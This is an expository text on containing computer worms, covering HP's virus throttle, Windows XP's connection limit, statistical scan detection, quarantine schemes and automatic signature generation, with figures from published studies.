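Throttles were never likely to be on every machine. The HP researchers called the idea altruistic because a throttle protects other people's machines from the one it runs on. The owner gets an early warning of infection and a less congested network, but puts up with the delays mainly for the benefit of others.

Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines, varying how many had throttles and repeating each arrangement ten times. With no throttles, the worm infected all 16 in a little over 20 minutes on average. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it, and it finished slightly sooner. With throttles on three-quarters of them, it infected about half as many machines in the same time. With throttles on all 16, it did not spread at all.

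The two published accounts disagree about what happened later in the 75% case. In the conference paper, Nimda had not reached every machine after more than 70 minutes, but in Virus Bulletin it infected all of them in about an hour.

The growth equation predicts a steadier improvement. A worm can infect a throttled machine but barely spreads from it, so if a fraction p of the machines have throttles, the contact rate falls from β to about (1 − p)β. Throttling half the machines should double the time an outbreak takes, and throttling three-quarters should quadruple it. The result at 75% roughly fits this prediction, but the result at 50% does not. Congestion may be one reason. If Nimda's own traffic was slowing it down, throttling some infected machines may have let the others spread it faster. The mismatch could also be due to chance, since there were only ten runs on 16 machines.

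The researchers pointed out that the trial was harsh, because Nimda scans nearby addresses more often than distant ones and all 16 machines were on the same small network. A single unthrottled machine could keep scanning its neighbours for as long as it ran.

Throttles reduced the worm's traffic more reliably than its spread. Traffic from the worm fell by about 25% when a quarter of the machines were throttled, by more than 50% when half were, and by around 90% when three-quarters were. Slammer did its damage through congestion, so throttling only some machines could have helped even where it prevented few infections.

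Throttles would not have turned Slammer into a slow worm, though. By the simple equation, thrott
les on three-quarters of vulnerable machines would have stretched its doubling time from 8.5 seconds to 34 seconds. With 99% coverage, it would have doubled every 14 minutes, about as fast as the simulated Code Red. Williamson and his colleagues expected throttles to be more effective when combined with anti-virus software. Their model of a worm spreading while people cleaned up infected machines suggested that throttling 50 to 60% of machines could greatly reduce an outbreak's impact.

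### Worms that stay under the limit

A worm that makes no more than one new contact a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither slows it nor raises an alarm. The HP researchers acknowledged this and argued that defenders already had other ways of dealing with slow worms.

How fast such a worm spreads depends on what fraction of the addresses it probes are vulnerable. If the open internet had 360,000 vulnerable machines, as it did for Code Red, a worm limited to one probe a second would double its infections every 2.3 hours. With Slammer's 75,000, it would double them every 11 hours. If every machine had a throttle, a worm would have to spread about this slowly to avoid detection, and people could respond in time.

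A worm can find targets much more easily inside an organisation. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, considered an organisation with 256 vulnerable machines spread evenly over a block of 65,536 addresses, so one local address in 256 is vulnerable. A worm that picks addresses from the whole internet will almost never hit one of these machines. If it aims half its probes at the local block, it finds one every 512 probes on average.

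At one probe a second, that takes 512 seconds, so Weaver and colleagues concluded that the number of infected machines would double about every 8.5 minutes. The worm would infect the whole organisation in less than two hours without exceeding the throttle's limit. If it aimed every probe at the local block, the number would double about every four minutes.

They proposed a limit of one probe a minute, which makes the worm spread 60 times slower. Its doubling time becomes 8.5 hours, or about four hours if it probes only the local block. They judged this slow enough for people to notice the problem and respond.

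Strictly, 512 seconds is 1/β rather than the doubling time. The doubling time is about six minutes at one probe a second and about six hours at one a minute. This correction doesn't change the conclusion. Starting from one machine, the worm would infect half of the 256 machines in about 47 minutes under the looser limit and 47 hours under the stricter one.

Resetting the throttle to one new contact a minute would make it unusable. The woman opening a news page would wait three minutes for the last of her pictures, and a busy hour of browsing could fill the queue. To enforce such a strict limit without obstructing ordinary work, a system needs better evidence than the fact that a destination is new. Weaver and colleagues used failed connections, which are common in scanning and much rarer in normal use.

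Another remedy is to make the targets harder to find. Weaver and colleagues noted that an organisation using private addresses can scatter its machines at random over about 16.8 million of them. The 256 vulnerable machines in their example would then occupy one address in 65,536. Even if the worm probed only that range, an infected machine making one attempt a second would need about 18 hours to find another vulnerable machine, so the original throttle would be strict enough.

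Weaver and colleagues had two further objections to throttles installed on individual machines. A worm can switch off the throttle on a machine it has taken over, as some viruses already did with anti-virus programs. Leaving even one machine without a throttle can also be dangerous, since an infected machine scanning ten addresses a second can try all 65,536 addresses in under two hours. They therefore wanted containment built into network equipment, as close to each machine as cost allowed. Williamson and his colleagues had also noticed the first problem, because the Bugbear virus had recently begun disabling firewalls, and they were working on ways to move the throttle into the network.

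### Email and instant messages

The throttle is easy to move into the network for email, because an organisation's outgoing messages usually pass through one mail server. Williamson described an email version in 2003 and tested it with real viruses. People write to new correspondents much less often than their computers contact new machines, so the limit can be far stricter. The Virus Bulletin article suggested a working set of about 20 addresses and one new address every ten minutes. At that rate, a virus would need three and a half days to reach 500 people in an address book, if nothing stopped it first.

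Throttling was more controversial for instant messaging. In 2003, Neal Hindocha and Eric Chien warned that harmful programs could spread very quickly through messaging systems and that throttling was unlikely to work there. Williamson and Parry responded the following year with data from a messaging server with 710 users. They found that normal use left room for an effective throttle, which would be fairly easy to run on the server. From the users' contact lists, they also concluded that even without a throttle, a harmful program would spread more slowly and less completely than Hindocha and Chien had predicted.

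The suitable limit varies from one new contact a second for web browsing to one every ten minutes for email, and each setting has to be based on records of what people normally do on that system. Other researchers developed different kinds of rate limit, and *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) treated the merits of such methods as a research question.

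### HP's product

HP was slow to sell the throttle, despite a promising laboratory result and an obvious market. Before its release, according to CRN's *HP Works On Software To Slow Computer Worms*, the company had installed it on 50 of its own servers, and nobody outside HP had tested it. HP shelved the product in August 2004. The software required changes to the operating system, which HP could make on Linux and its own version of Unix but not on Windows, which ran on most of the machines that worms were infecting. "We don't own Windows," an HP executive said in IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling product*.

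Later that year HP got around the problem by using a network driver, as TechNewsWorld's *HP Claims Virus Throttler Snuffs Out Worms* reported. Fisher (2005), in *HPs Virus Throttle Aims to Halt Worms Spread*, reported the throttle's release for HP's ProLiant servers in February 2005. It came in a $149 add-on pack, according to CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms*, and owners of HP's 5300xl network switches could download a version free.

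HP's marketing went well beyond the test results. In *HP Takes New Turn With ProCurve*, a marketing director for HP's network division told InternetNews that throttling could have prevented Slammer's rapid spread. That would have required throttles on nearly every vulnerable machine, and a paid extra for one manufacturer's servers would never have reached that many. A company that bought throttling could reasonably expect to limit the damage on its own network.

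The version for switches solved the problem of worms disabling the software, since a worm on a desktop computer cannot easily reconfigure the switch it is connected to. Administrators could set the switch to send a warning, slow a suspect machine's connections or block them. In its manual, HP said only that the feature would help reduce a worm's impact and give administrators more time to isolate infected machines, which was a more modest claim than the marketing one.

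HP's *Virus Throttling (5300xl Switches Only)* explains that the switch version acted only on routed traffic, which passes from one section of a network to another. A worm could still spread at full speed within a section. A later HP guide warned customers not to use the feature with certain Windows naming services, network scanners or file-sharing programs, because their bursts of traffic could look like a worm's. The HP researchers had run into much the same exceptions in 2003.

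Some customers reported worse trouble. In *5308XL Virus-Throttling* (2005), a post on HP's support forum, one reported losing all management access to a switch a couple of hours after enabling the feature, although it was set only to send warnings. In *5308xl virus throttling freezes switch* (2006), another described a switch that froze with throttling on, and froze sooner at the most sensitive setting. A frozen switch disconnects every machine attached to it, a risk that the laboratory trials did not measure, though two forum posts can't show how common such failures were. HP has since retired the 5300xl but carried the feature over to later switches.

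### The connection limit in Windows XP

Microsoft could limit far more machines than HP could because it owned Windows. Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP released in August 2004, allowed a machine only ten incomplete outgoing TCP connection attempts at a time. Windows queued further attempts, released them at a fixed rate, and recorded event 4226 in the machine's log.

The reasoning differed from Williamson's. As MC Press Online's *Windows XP SP2* explained, most of a worm's connection attempts fail because it tries random addresses. These attempts stay incomplete until they time out. A connection to a working server normally completes in a fraction of a second and then stops counting towards the limit of ten. Windows therefore didn't need to keep a record of which addresses a machine had contacted. Someone could contact dozens of new websites a minute without reaching the limit,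 provided the sites answered.

Many websites described the limit as ten connections a second. abc.se's *Nätverksproblem med Windows XP SP2*, a Swedish guide that quotes Microsoft's documentation, corrects this to ten unfinished attempts at once. The difference matters for a worm that has to wait for replies. With ten attempts in parallel instead of a hundred, Code Red would have made about one probe a second instead of 11 and spread roughly a tenth as fast. This is only an illustration, since Code Red attacked older versions of Windows and the calculation ignores the rate at which Windows released queued attempts.

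A developer quoted in EventTracker's *Event Id 4226* similarly claimed that Sasser, a worm of spring 2004, would have taken much longer to spread if the limit had already been in place. The limit would not have slowed Slammer, which used UDP. The limit also lacked the throttle's final cut-off, so a worm could keep spreading slowly for as long as the machine was running.

Because the limit came with a general update, it covered people who would never have installed a throttle, including home users like those whose machines had kept Code Red going. It also inconvenienced some users. On 18 September 2004, within weeks of the update's release, SpeedGuide's *Additional XP SP2 tweaks* (2004) explained how to remove the limit, mainly for servers and file-sharing programs that open many connections. gHacks' *EventID 4226* reported that Windows Vista had the limit too, and that users of file-sharing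 programs were likely to notice slow downloads and timeouts. Zobel (2010), a product manager at the software company Paessler, was still telling customers to alter Windows if the limit interfered with the company's tools for testing and monitoring networks.

These complaints came from people whose programs behave somewhat like worms, and who faced more than an occasional one-second delay. The limit was still useful for everybody else after these people removed it. If a tenth of users had removed it, and everyone else's machines spread a worm at a tenth of the normal rate, the worm would have spread at only about a fifth of its full speed.

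## Detecting and isolating infected machines

Quarantine cuts a particular machine off from the rest of the network, as the throttle does once its queue is full. A system that quarantines machines automatically needs good evidence of infection after a machine has sent only a few probes, because each further probe may infect another machine.

### Signs that a machine is scanning

A scanning worm picks addresses without knowing which are in use, so it sends many of its probes to unused ones. Uninfected machines rarely contact unused addresses. By 2004 two companies, Forescout and Mirage Networks, were selling devices that monitored the unused addresses inside an organisation's network and blocked any machine that tried to reach them.

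How well this works depends on how many addresses are empty. Jung, Paxson and colleagues studied two research sites in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004). At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, machines occupied only 4.4% of about 132,000 addresses, so a random local probe would hit an empty one about 95% of the time. The International Computer Science Institute used 42% of its 512 addresses, so a random probe there would hit an empty one only 58% of the time.

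Failed connections, which are rare in normal use, are a broader sign of infection. A worm's probe fails if no machine uses the address, or if the machine there doesn't run the service the worm attacks.

The throttle relies on a third sign, an unusual number of new destinations. Jung, Milito and Paxson later built a statistical test on the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations (*On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, 2008). New destinations can be counted at once, whereas a failure may become certain only after a wait. But this sign also picks out some healthy machines, as the HP researchers had recognised. When Weaver and colleagues ran a simulated throttle on the Berkeley laboratory's outgoing traffic, three servers that look up domain names built up queues of between 3,416 and 11,395 requests. Three people's web browsing built up queues of 15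 to 18, enough for a noticeable delay but far below the cut-off of 100.

### Testing each connection as it happens

One failed connection proves little, since anyone can mistype an address. To decide how many failures are enough, Jung and colleagues adapted sequential hypothesis testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The method weighs each observation as it arrives and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They called their version the threshold random walk.

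The test considers only first contacts, meaning attempts to reach a machine that the sender has not contacted before. Let θ₀ be the probability that a normal machine's first contact succeeds, and θ₁ the same probability for a scanner. The test keeps a likelihood ratio Λ, which says how much more probable the observed results would be if the machine were scanning than if it were normal. Λ starts at 1, and each result multiplies it:

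- after a success, by θ₁/θ₀
- after a failure, by (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)

Suppose 80% of a normal machine's first contacts succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's do. A failure then multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a success divides it by 4.

The user chooses a detection probability D and a tolerable false alarm probability F. The test classifies a machine as a scanner when Λ reaches D/F, and as normal when Λ falls to (1 − D)/(1 − F). For D = 99% and F = 1%, these thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row bring Λ to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which is above the upper threshold. Four successes in a row clear the machine. With mixed results, the test continues until there are four more failures than successes, or four more successes than failures.

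The upper threshold limits false alarms because every sequence of results that takes Λ to 99 or more is at least 99 times as probable from a scanner as from a normal machine. The same ratio holds for all such sequences together, so the test is at least 99 times as likely to flag a scanner as a normal machine, and it can flag at most about 1% of normal machines. In this example it flags 1 in 257, or 0.4%, because the fourth failure takes Λ well past 99.

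With these settings, Jung and colleagues' approximate formula predicts that a scanner will be caught after an average of 5.4 attempts. The exact average is 6.6, because the formula leaves out the overshoot.

The 0.4% error rate applies to every healthy machine, so if one machine in 1,000 is infected, a system using this test would block about four healthy machines for each infected one. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, expected users to set F at a small fraction of a percentage point. At F = 0.01%, the threshold rises to 9,900, and failures must outnumber successes by seven. About 94% of the blocked machines would then be infected. Three extra probes therefore reduce false alarms considerably if failures are independent, as the model assumes.

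### Results on recorded traffic

Jung and colleagues tested whether the method could detect outside machines scanning each site, using a day of recorded incoming connections from each. They compared it with two existing programs, Bro and Snort. Bro, which both sites already used, flagged an outside machine once it had tried 20 different local addresses. For some services, it counted only failed attempts. Snort flagged any machine that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. The table shows the results for the Berkeley laboratory, excluding machines that tried fewer than four addresses.

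| | Threshold random walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners and suspected scanners flagged, of 813 | 780 | 121 | 91 |
| Apparently normal machines flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average number of addresses tried before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new test, which looks for failed connections. Nobody knew for certain which outside machines were scanning, so the researchers classed a machine as suspect if it had failed to connect to at least 80% of the addresses it tried. They admitted that using failures both to label machines and to detect them was "nearly circular". The 121 scanners that Bro had found independently are better evidence, and the new test caught all of them about five times as early as Bro did.

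Nearly all the false alarms came from web crawlers and from proxies, which forward requests from many users. A crawler does scan the site, so whether to block it is a policy question that better statistics would not settle.

Attackers can also manipulate the test. A scanner can keep Λ low by mixing its probes with connections to servers known to answer. An attacker can get an innocent machine blocked by forging its address as the source of failed connection attempts, so the laboratory kept a list of important outside machines that it would never block. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) re-examined the method for networks where machines and services come and go. Legitimate connections are more likely to fail on these networks, so a failure is weaker evidence of scanning.

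### Watching machines inside the network

To contain a worm, an organisation has to watch its own machines rather than outside ones. Schechter and colleagues found two difficulties in adapting the test to do this.

A local machine usually has a good record before a worm infects it, which delays detection. After three successes, the likelihood ratio Λ stands at 1/64, and the worm would then need seven failures in a row to be caught instead of four. Examining the results in reverse order, most recent first, solves this because the good record then comes last. Updating Λ as before, but never letting it fall below 1, is much simpler and provably gives the same answer.

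The second difficulty is delay. Most failed attempts produce no reply, so the system can count them as failures only after a timeout. If the timeout is three seconds, a worm sending 4,000 probes a second, as Slammer did on average, would send 12,000 before the first failure counted. On the open internet, those probes would have infected about 0.2 machines on average. But in an organisation with one vulnerable machine for every 256 addresses, a worm aiming half its probes locally would hit more than 20 vulnerable machines.

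Schechter and colleagues therefore paired the test with a limit on new connections. The limit counts each first contact as a failure until a reply arrives, so it can halt a burst immediately. The slower test then determines whether the machine is infected.

### Dividing the network into cells

Weaver and colleagues designed a simpler detector that could run in cheap, fast network equipment. They proposed dividing an organisation's network into small cells, with a device at the edge of each. A worm can spread freely inside a cell, but the device blocks infected machines from reaching other cells. Ideally, the devices are built into the switches nearest the machines, out of the worm's reach.

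Each device keeps a count for every machine it watches. The count rises by one with each new connection attempt and falls by two if a reply comes, so a failure adds one overall and a success subtracts one. With the success rates used above, this is the same as tracking Λ, but the hardware only has to add and subtract. When the count passes a threshold, the device blocks the machine. The count also falls by one each minute while it is positive, so occasional failures don't accumulate.

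A blocked machine cannot open new connections, but it can continue existing ones and accept most new connections from others. A healthy file server blocked by mistake could therefore keep serving files. Weaver and colleagues noted that an organisation could instead block all of a machine's traffic, which would give more protection but cause more disruption when the alarm is false.

"Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms" reported that its methods could stop a scanning machine after fewer than 10 scans. That fits the threshold of 5 that the paper considered sufficient for outside scanners, but it suggested starting with 10 for containing worms. At that threshold, an idle machine would make about 10 failed attempts before the device blocked it, and a busy one could make about 30, because in the main test successful connections could lower a machine's count to −20. The real numbers would be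 slightly higher, because the detector saved memory by letting different connections share an entry and so missed about a fifth of attempts.

### Testing on a 6,000-machine site

Weaver and colleagues ran the detector on 72 minutes of traffic between the Berkeley laboratory's 6,000 machines and the internet, recorded on a Friday afternoon. More than 470 outside addresses reached a count of 5 or more. The researchers checked about 40 of these by hand and found one false alarm.

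Among the laboratory's own machines, six passed a threshold of 5 and three passed 10. The researchers attributed all six to harmless causes, such as a misconfigured program, file sharing and software that monitored printers. An automatic system with a threshold of 10 would have blocked three healthy machines in a little over an hour. That is a small share of 6,000, and administrators could exempt known harmless programs. But if an exemption makes devices ignore scanning on one service, they can't stop a worm that attacks that service.

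The recording contained only traffic crossing the laboratory's link to the internet. Containment between cells would require classifying internal traffic, but Weaver and colleagues could not obtain any, and they wrote that performance inside an organisation could "only be partly inferred" from their results. This was a serious gap because file sharing and printing are common inside an organisation and had already caused some of the alarms. The test shows that the detector recognises scanners well, but it doesn't give a reliable false alarm rate for containment between cells.

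### What decides whether an outbreak dies out

A device always lets some probes through before it blocks a machine, and the outbreak dies out only if those probes infect fewer than one other machine on average. For address blocking, this epidemic threshold was a limit on reaction time. For a detector that counts probes, it is easier to write it as

s × p × v = 1

where s is the number of probes a machine can make before it is blocked, p is the share of them aimed inside the organisation, and v is the fraction of internal addresses that are vulnerable. The worm's speed does not appear, provided that the device can count as fast as the worm can scan.

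If an infected machine can send 10 probes before it is isolated, and half of them go to addresses inside the organisation, an outbreak dies out as long as fewer than 20% of those addresses are vulnerable. If a busy machine is allowed 30 probes, the limit falls to 6.7%. Both limits are well above the density in an organisation with one vulnerable address in 256, where each infected machine would infect between 0.02 and 0.06 others. A more sensitive detector raises the limit in direct proportion but causes more false alarms. Spreading the same machines over more addresses lowers the share that are vulnerable without causing more false alarms.

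Cell size matters because the device does not see probes that stay inside a cell. Suppose a worm searches its own cell first, infects every vulnerable machine there, and only then probes outside. Each of those machines has its own allowance of ten probes. For a cell of n addresses the threshold becomes

(1 + (n − 1)v) × s × p × v = 1

where the first bracket is the number of infected machines in the cell. If each machine has a cell to itself, the permissible density is still 20%. With 16 addresses in a cell it drops to 8.7%, and with 256 to 2.6%.

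An attacker can also lower the threshold if an infected machine can obtain several network addresses, because it gets a fresh allowance of probes with each one. With five addresses, the permissible density of vulnerable machines falls to a fifth.

### Sharing alarms within an organisation

Above the threshold, a fixed limit only slows the worm. Weaver and colleagues proposed that the devices send one another a notice of every block and lower their limits as the blocks accumulate. If X machines are currently blocked across the organisation, each device multiplies its usual limit by (1 − c)^X, where c is a very small constant. The system can therefore start with a generous limit, which keeps false alarms rare on an ordinary day.

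They simulated each case 5,000 times in an organisation with 131,072 addresses in 512 cells. The limit started at 10, and the worm aimed half its probes inside the organisation. They gave the epidemic threshold for this arrangement as a density of both .02 and 20%, but the formula above supports 20%. Sharing alarms hardly changed the threshold, because an outbreak that dies out quickly causes too few blocks to matter. Above the threshold, sharing alarms greatly reduced the share of vulnerable machines that the worm infected.

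Suppose 25% of the addresses are vulnerable, so each infected machine at first infects 1.25 others. Without sharing, the worm would eventually infect about 37% of the vulnerable machines under the standard theory of epidemics. With c at 0.0003, the largest value tested, the limit falls to 8 once about 740 machines, or about 2% of the vulnerable ones, are blocked. Each infected machine then infects only one other, and the outbreak begins to shrink.

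The simulation assumed that alarms travelled instantly. Weaver and colleagues calculated that if a device notified the other cells one at a time, and the worm probed as fast as the device sent messages, the worm could make about 256 probes before the warning had any effect. They suggested starting with the cells that the infected machine had contacted most recently.

They were more worried about what they called cooperative collapse, in which a few false alarms make every device stricter, which causes more false alarms and makes the devices stricter still. The network could shut itself down with no worm present. An attacker who controlled machines in several cells could start this deliberately by using them to scan. Setting a minimum value for the limit would prevent a complete shutdown, but it might let a worm keep spreading slowly. The researchers left the choice open and wrote that better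 models of the risk were needed.

### Releasing machines after a fixed time

Even a good detector will sometimes isolate a healthy machine, and the interruption can be long if the machine has to wait for a person to inspect it. In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) proposed isolating a machine as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious and releasing it after a short fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. If it still looks suspicious, the system isolates it again. The system blocks only the service involved when the detector can identify it. They called the principle "assume guilty before proven innocent" and compared the idea to the quarantines used against SARS that year.

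Let L be the length of a quarantine. Suppose an infected machine is free for an average of 1/λ₁ before the detector flags it, and a healthy machine for an average of 1/λ₂ before a false alarm. An infected machine alternates between free periods averaging 1/λ₁ and quarantines of length L. The share of infected machines in quarantine at any moment is therefore

p₁ = λ₁L / (1 + λ₁L)

and the share of healthy machines in quarantine is

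p₂ = λ₂L / (1 + λ₂L)

Only free machines can infect others or catch the worm, so the growth equation becomes

di/dt = β(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)i(1 − i)

The worm still follows the S-shaped curve, with a lower contact rate.

Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, ten of them infected at the start, and each infected machine sending 4,000 probes a second. The detector took five seconds on average to flag an infected machine, each quarantine lasted ten seconds, and each healthy machine triggered two false alarms a day. At any time, two-thirds of the infected machines are therefore in quarantine, which cuts the contact rate to a third. By the equation, the worm's doubling time rises from about 10 seconds to 30, and it needs about six and a half minutes to infect half the population instead of two.

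The detector raises so many false alarms that it would be intolerable without automatic release. With it, false alarms isolate each healthy machine for a total of 20 seconds a day, so about 17 of the 75,000 are wrongly isolated at any moment. If each isolated machine had to wait an hour for an inspection, about 5,800 would be isolated at a time, and staff would have to handle well over 100,000 alarms a day.

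Timed release also makes containment much weaker. The same detector with permanent quarantine would have stopped the outbreak, because a machine infected with a Slammer-like worm infects only about 0.35 others in the five seconds before it is quarantined. With timed release, the infected machines return every ten seconds and the worm continues to grow. Lengthening the quarantine to one minute would slow the worm further, to a doubling time of about two minutes, but each healthy machine would lose two minutes a day.

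Quarantine slows the worm, but people have to clean infected machines to stop it. In the version of the model where staff clean both quarantined and unquarantined infected machines, the ten-second quarantine raises the epidemic threshold almost threefold. To end the outbreak, staff would have to clean a machine within about 37 seconds of infection on average, instead of about 14 without quarantine, which is still impossible. Against the simulated Code Red, the same settings would give staff an hour instead of 20 minutes, which a small, well-staffed organisation might manage.

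Another weakness is that the model assumes false alarms are spread evenly across healthy machines. In the Berkeley traffic, they came from a few machines with unusual but legitimate jobs. Releasing such a machine after ten seconds would do little good, because the detector would flag it again almost at once, as it would an infected one, so administrators would have to exempt it. Zou and colleagues recognised that machines with different alarm rates needed further study and wanted a later version to adjust the length of quarantine as an outbreak worsened.

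### Internet providers and walled gardens

Some internet providers isolate infected customers for days instead of seconds. They use a walled garden, a restricted connection that shows a warning and allows only a short list of websites. Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018), in *Let Me Out!*, studied a European provider with several million customers, whose walled garden allowed 41 sites, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banking.

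The provider relied on reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks compromised machines, and did not quarantine anyone at weekends. This system is far too slow to contain a new outbreak. It is meant to stop already infected machines from doing further harm and to get their owners to clean them.

Customers could restore their connection at once by filling in a form describing what they had done about the infection. After two quarantines within 30 days, they lost this option and had to deal with the provider's staff. Anyone who did nothing was released from quarantine after 30 days. A first mistake by the customer or the provider therefore caused little disruption, but repeated infections led to closer checks.

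Between April and October 2017 the provider quarantined 1,208 customers 1,736 times. The researchers counted a customer as clean if the same infection did not reappear within 30 days of release. By that measure, 73% cleaned their machines during the first quarantine, including 71% of those who released themselves and 75% of those whom staff released. In the second quarantine these rates were 48% and 63%, and customers who released themselves while still infected typically left after less than four hours.

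About 10% of the customers complained about the disruption and 3% threatened to leave the provider. Some ran shops, restaurants or, in one case, a small medical clinic on a home connection, and the quarantine had cut off their payment terminals. In a few cases a technician found no infection, and the customer stayed in quarantine longer while the provider dealt with the apparent false alarm.

This study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many customers would have removed the infection anyway. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that the same research group later ran with the same provider. The trial dealt with Mirai, a worm-like program that scans for internet-connected devices such as cameras and video recorders. The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to a walled garden, an email warning, or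 no warning for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The walled garden worked, but email made no measurable difference. The walled garden's clearest benefit was speed, since most of the infections in that group would probably have disappeared within two weeks without it. After five days, 88% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 60% of those who received no warning. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 4% of the time.

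Mirai is held in a device's memory, so switching the device off removes it. That probably explains many of the recoveries in the group that received no warning. Some other infections survive a restart, so the result may not apply to them. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why the devices stayed clean. Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices within minutes in their laboratory, yet only 5 of 97 customers in an earlier group reappeared in the infection records during the following five months.

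The provider pays most of the cost of this kind of quarantine, but much of the benefit goes to people on other networks. More than a quarter of customers in the 2018 study asked the provider for extra help. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantine as effective but "costly and difficult to scale". A provider that isolates its customers also risks losing them to a competitor that doesn't.

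## Sharing an alarm between independent networks

Devices on a network owned by one organisation can act on each other's alarms without question. A network has less reason to trust a warning from another organisation, and a mistaken or forged one could make it cut off its own users. It has only minutes to decide whether to start blocking traffic, or seconds if the worm is as fast as Slammer. Networks that want to stop a worm together therefore have to agree in advance on what a warning must contain and how much evidence is enough to act on.

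The engineers who blocked port 1434 against Slammer in January 2003 had an easier decision because they could check their colleagues' reports against the flood of traffic on their own networks, but by then it was too late to contain the worm.

### Producing a signature automatically

The most useful thing to share is a signature, a piece of content that occurs in every copy of a worm and in little else, because one signature can stop every copy. In 2004 specialists still wrote signatures by hand. They had to capture the worm and take its code apart, which took hours or days. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) described a program, EarlyBird, that could find a signature in seconds by counting repeated content in network traffic.

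EarlyBird looks for identical content sent from many machines to many others, a pattern that worms produce and ordinary programs rarely do. It splits the traffic crossing a network's link into overlapping 40-byte strings. When a string has been sent to the same port three times within a minute, EarlyBird starts counting the different addresses that send it and the different addresses that receive it. Once there are about 30 of each, it reports the string as a worm signature.

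To keep up with the traffic, EarlyBird tracks only about one string in 64, and worm writers cannot predict which ones. It still has a 99.6% chance of tracking at least one of a worm's strings if 400 bytes of the worm are the same in every copy, as they were in all the worms known at the time.

Singh and colleagues chose the thresholds by studying a link at the University of California, San Diego, that served about 5,000 machines. In a typical minute, 94.5% of packet contents appeared only once. Within ten minutes, more than a thousand strings had at least two senders and two recipients, but only five or six had passed the threshold of 30. Two of those came from live worms. The others were harmless strings that recurred regularly enough for the researchers to list them as exceptions.

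EarlyBird found Slammer's signature within one second when the threshold was two senders and two recipients, and within five seconds when it was 30 of each. The lower threshold would have produced about a hundred times as many signatures, most of them probably false alarms.

These times come from a network that thousands of Slammer-infected machines were already probing. At the start of an outbreak, there are few senders to count. An infected machine sending 4,000 probes a second would reach a network of 65,536 addresses about once every 16 seconds. By the growth equation, the thirtieth sender would reach that network about 50 seconds into the outbreak, when the worm had infected about 70 machines. A content filter had to be active within about 80 seconds to hold Slammer to 1% of its targets, which would leave about 30 seconds to alert other networks.

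In eight months of use, EarlyBird detected every outbreak reported on public security mailing lists, and it found several worms before anyone had published a signature for them. One of these, Kibvu.B, spread so slowly that it made only 37 infection attempts in the 40 minutes EarlyBird needed to reach its threshold.

EarlyBird also picked out more than 2,000 harmless strings, nearly all of them standard headers in email and web traffic. The researchers could exclude these automatically, and they warned that blocking even a significant part of web traffic by mistake "could have disastrous consequences". Junk email and popular files on BitTorrent were harder to exclude. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system whose traffic resembles a worm's, because many users send pieces of the same file to many others. The researchers let EarlyBird block traffic only on a small scale, on a laboratory switch.

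### Why several monitors are faster than one

Kim and Karp (2004) designed Autograph to avoid false alarms by examining less traffic. It first identifies outside machines that have failed to connect to local addresses, a sign of scanning. It then stores what those machines send, divides it into blocks, and counts how many connections contain each block. The most common blocks become signatures, except any that came from only one sender. Autograph works only on TCP, so it could not have detected Slammer.

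Kim and Karp based their simulated outbreak on the Code Red simulation by Moore and colleagues. They placed monitors in 63 networks, which was 1% of the networks containing vulnerable machines, and measured how long it took to collect five copies of the worm.

| Arrangement | Time to collect five copies | Share of vulnerable machines infected by then |
|---|---|---|
| A typical monitor working alone | over 150 minutes | over 25% |
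| The first of 63 monitors to succeed | about 66 minutes | under 1% |
| The first of 63, with monitors sharing the addresses of scanners | about 25 minutes | under 1% |

A network that relies on its own monitor will usually find a worm's signature too late. Networks that share alarms can all use the signature from whichever monitor first collects enough copies of the worm, provided the other networks accept it.

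Sharing the addresses of suspected scanners requires less trust, because a monitor responds only by storing and examining traffic from those addresses. To guard against forged scans, Kim and Karp proposed that the monitor answer each suspicious connection request and wait for the sender to complete the exchange. A sender using a forged address would not receive the answer, so it could not reply correctly.

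Kim and Karp also measured the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by mixing simulated worm traffic with a day of real web traffic from one research institute. When one failed connection was enough to make a machine suspicious, Autograph produced the worm's signature before 1% of vulnerable machines were infected, over a wide range of other settings. Requiring more failures delayed the signature but reduced the number of signatures that matched harmless traffic. With the settings at two failures and 15 suspicious connections, there were no such false matches, and Autograph still found the worm before 2% of vulnerable machines were infected. Kim and Karp did not claim that these settings would suit other sites. In this test Autograph looked for signatures only every ten minutes, which was often enough for Code Red but would be too slow for a worm that doubled in seconds.

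### How false evidence misleads a signature generator

A network that receives a signature gets a byte string and a port number. It can search its own recorded traffic for the string to estimate how much legitimate traffic a filter would block, but it cannot tell whether a worm elsewhere is really spreading with that string.

Even an honest sender may be mistaken, because an attacker can supply the evidence for a signature. Singh and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who obtains a document before it is published and sends parts of it around in the pattern of a worm. This could lead EarlyBird to produce a signature for the text, and filters would then block the document when it was released. Checking the signature against older traffic would not help, because the document would not have appeared there.

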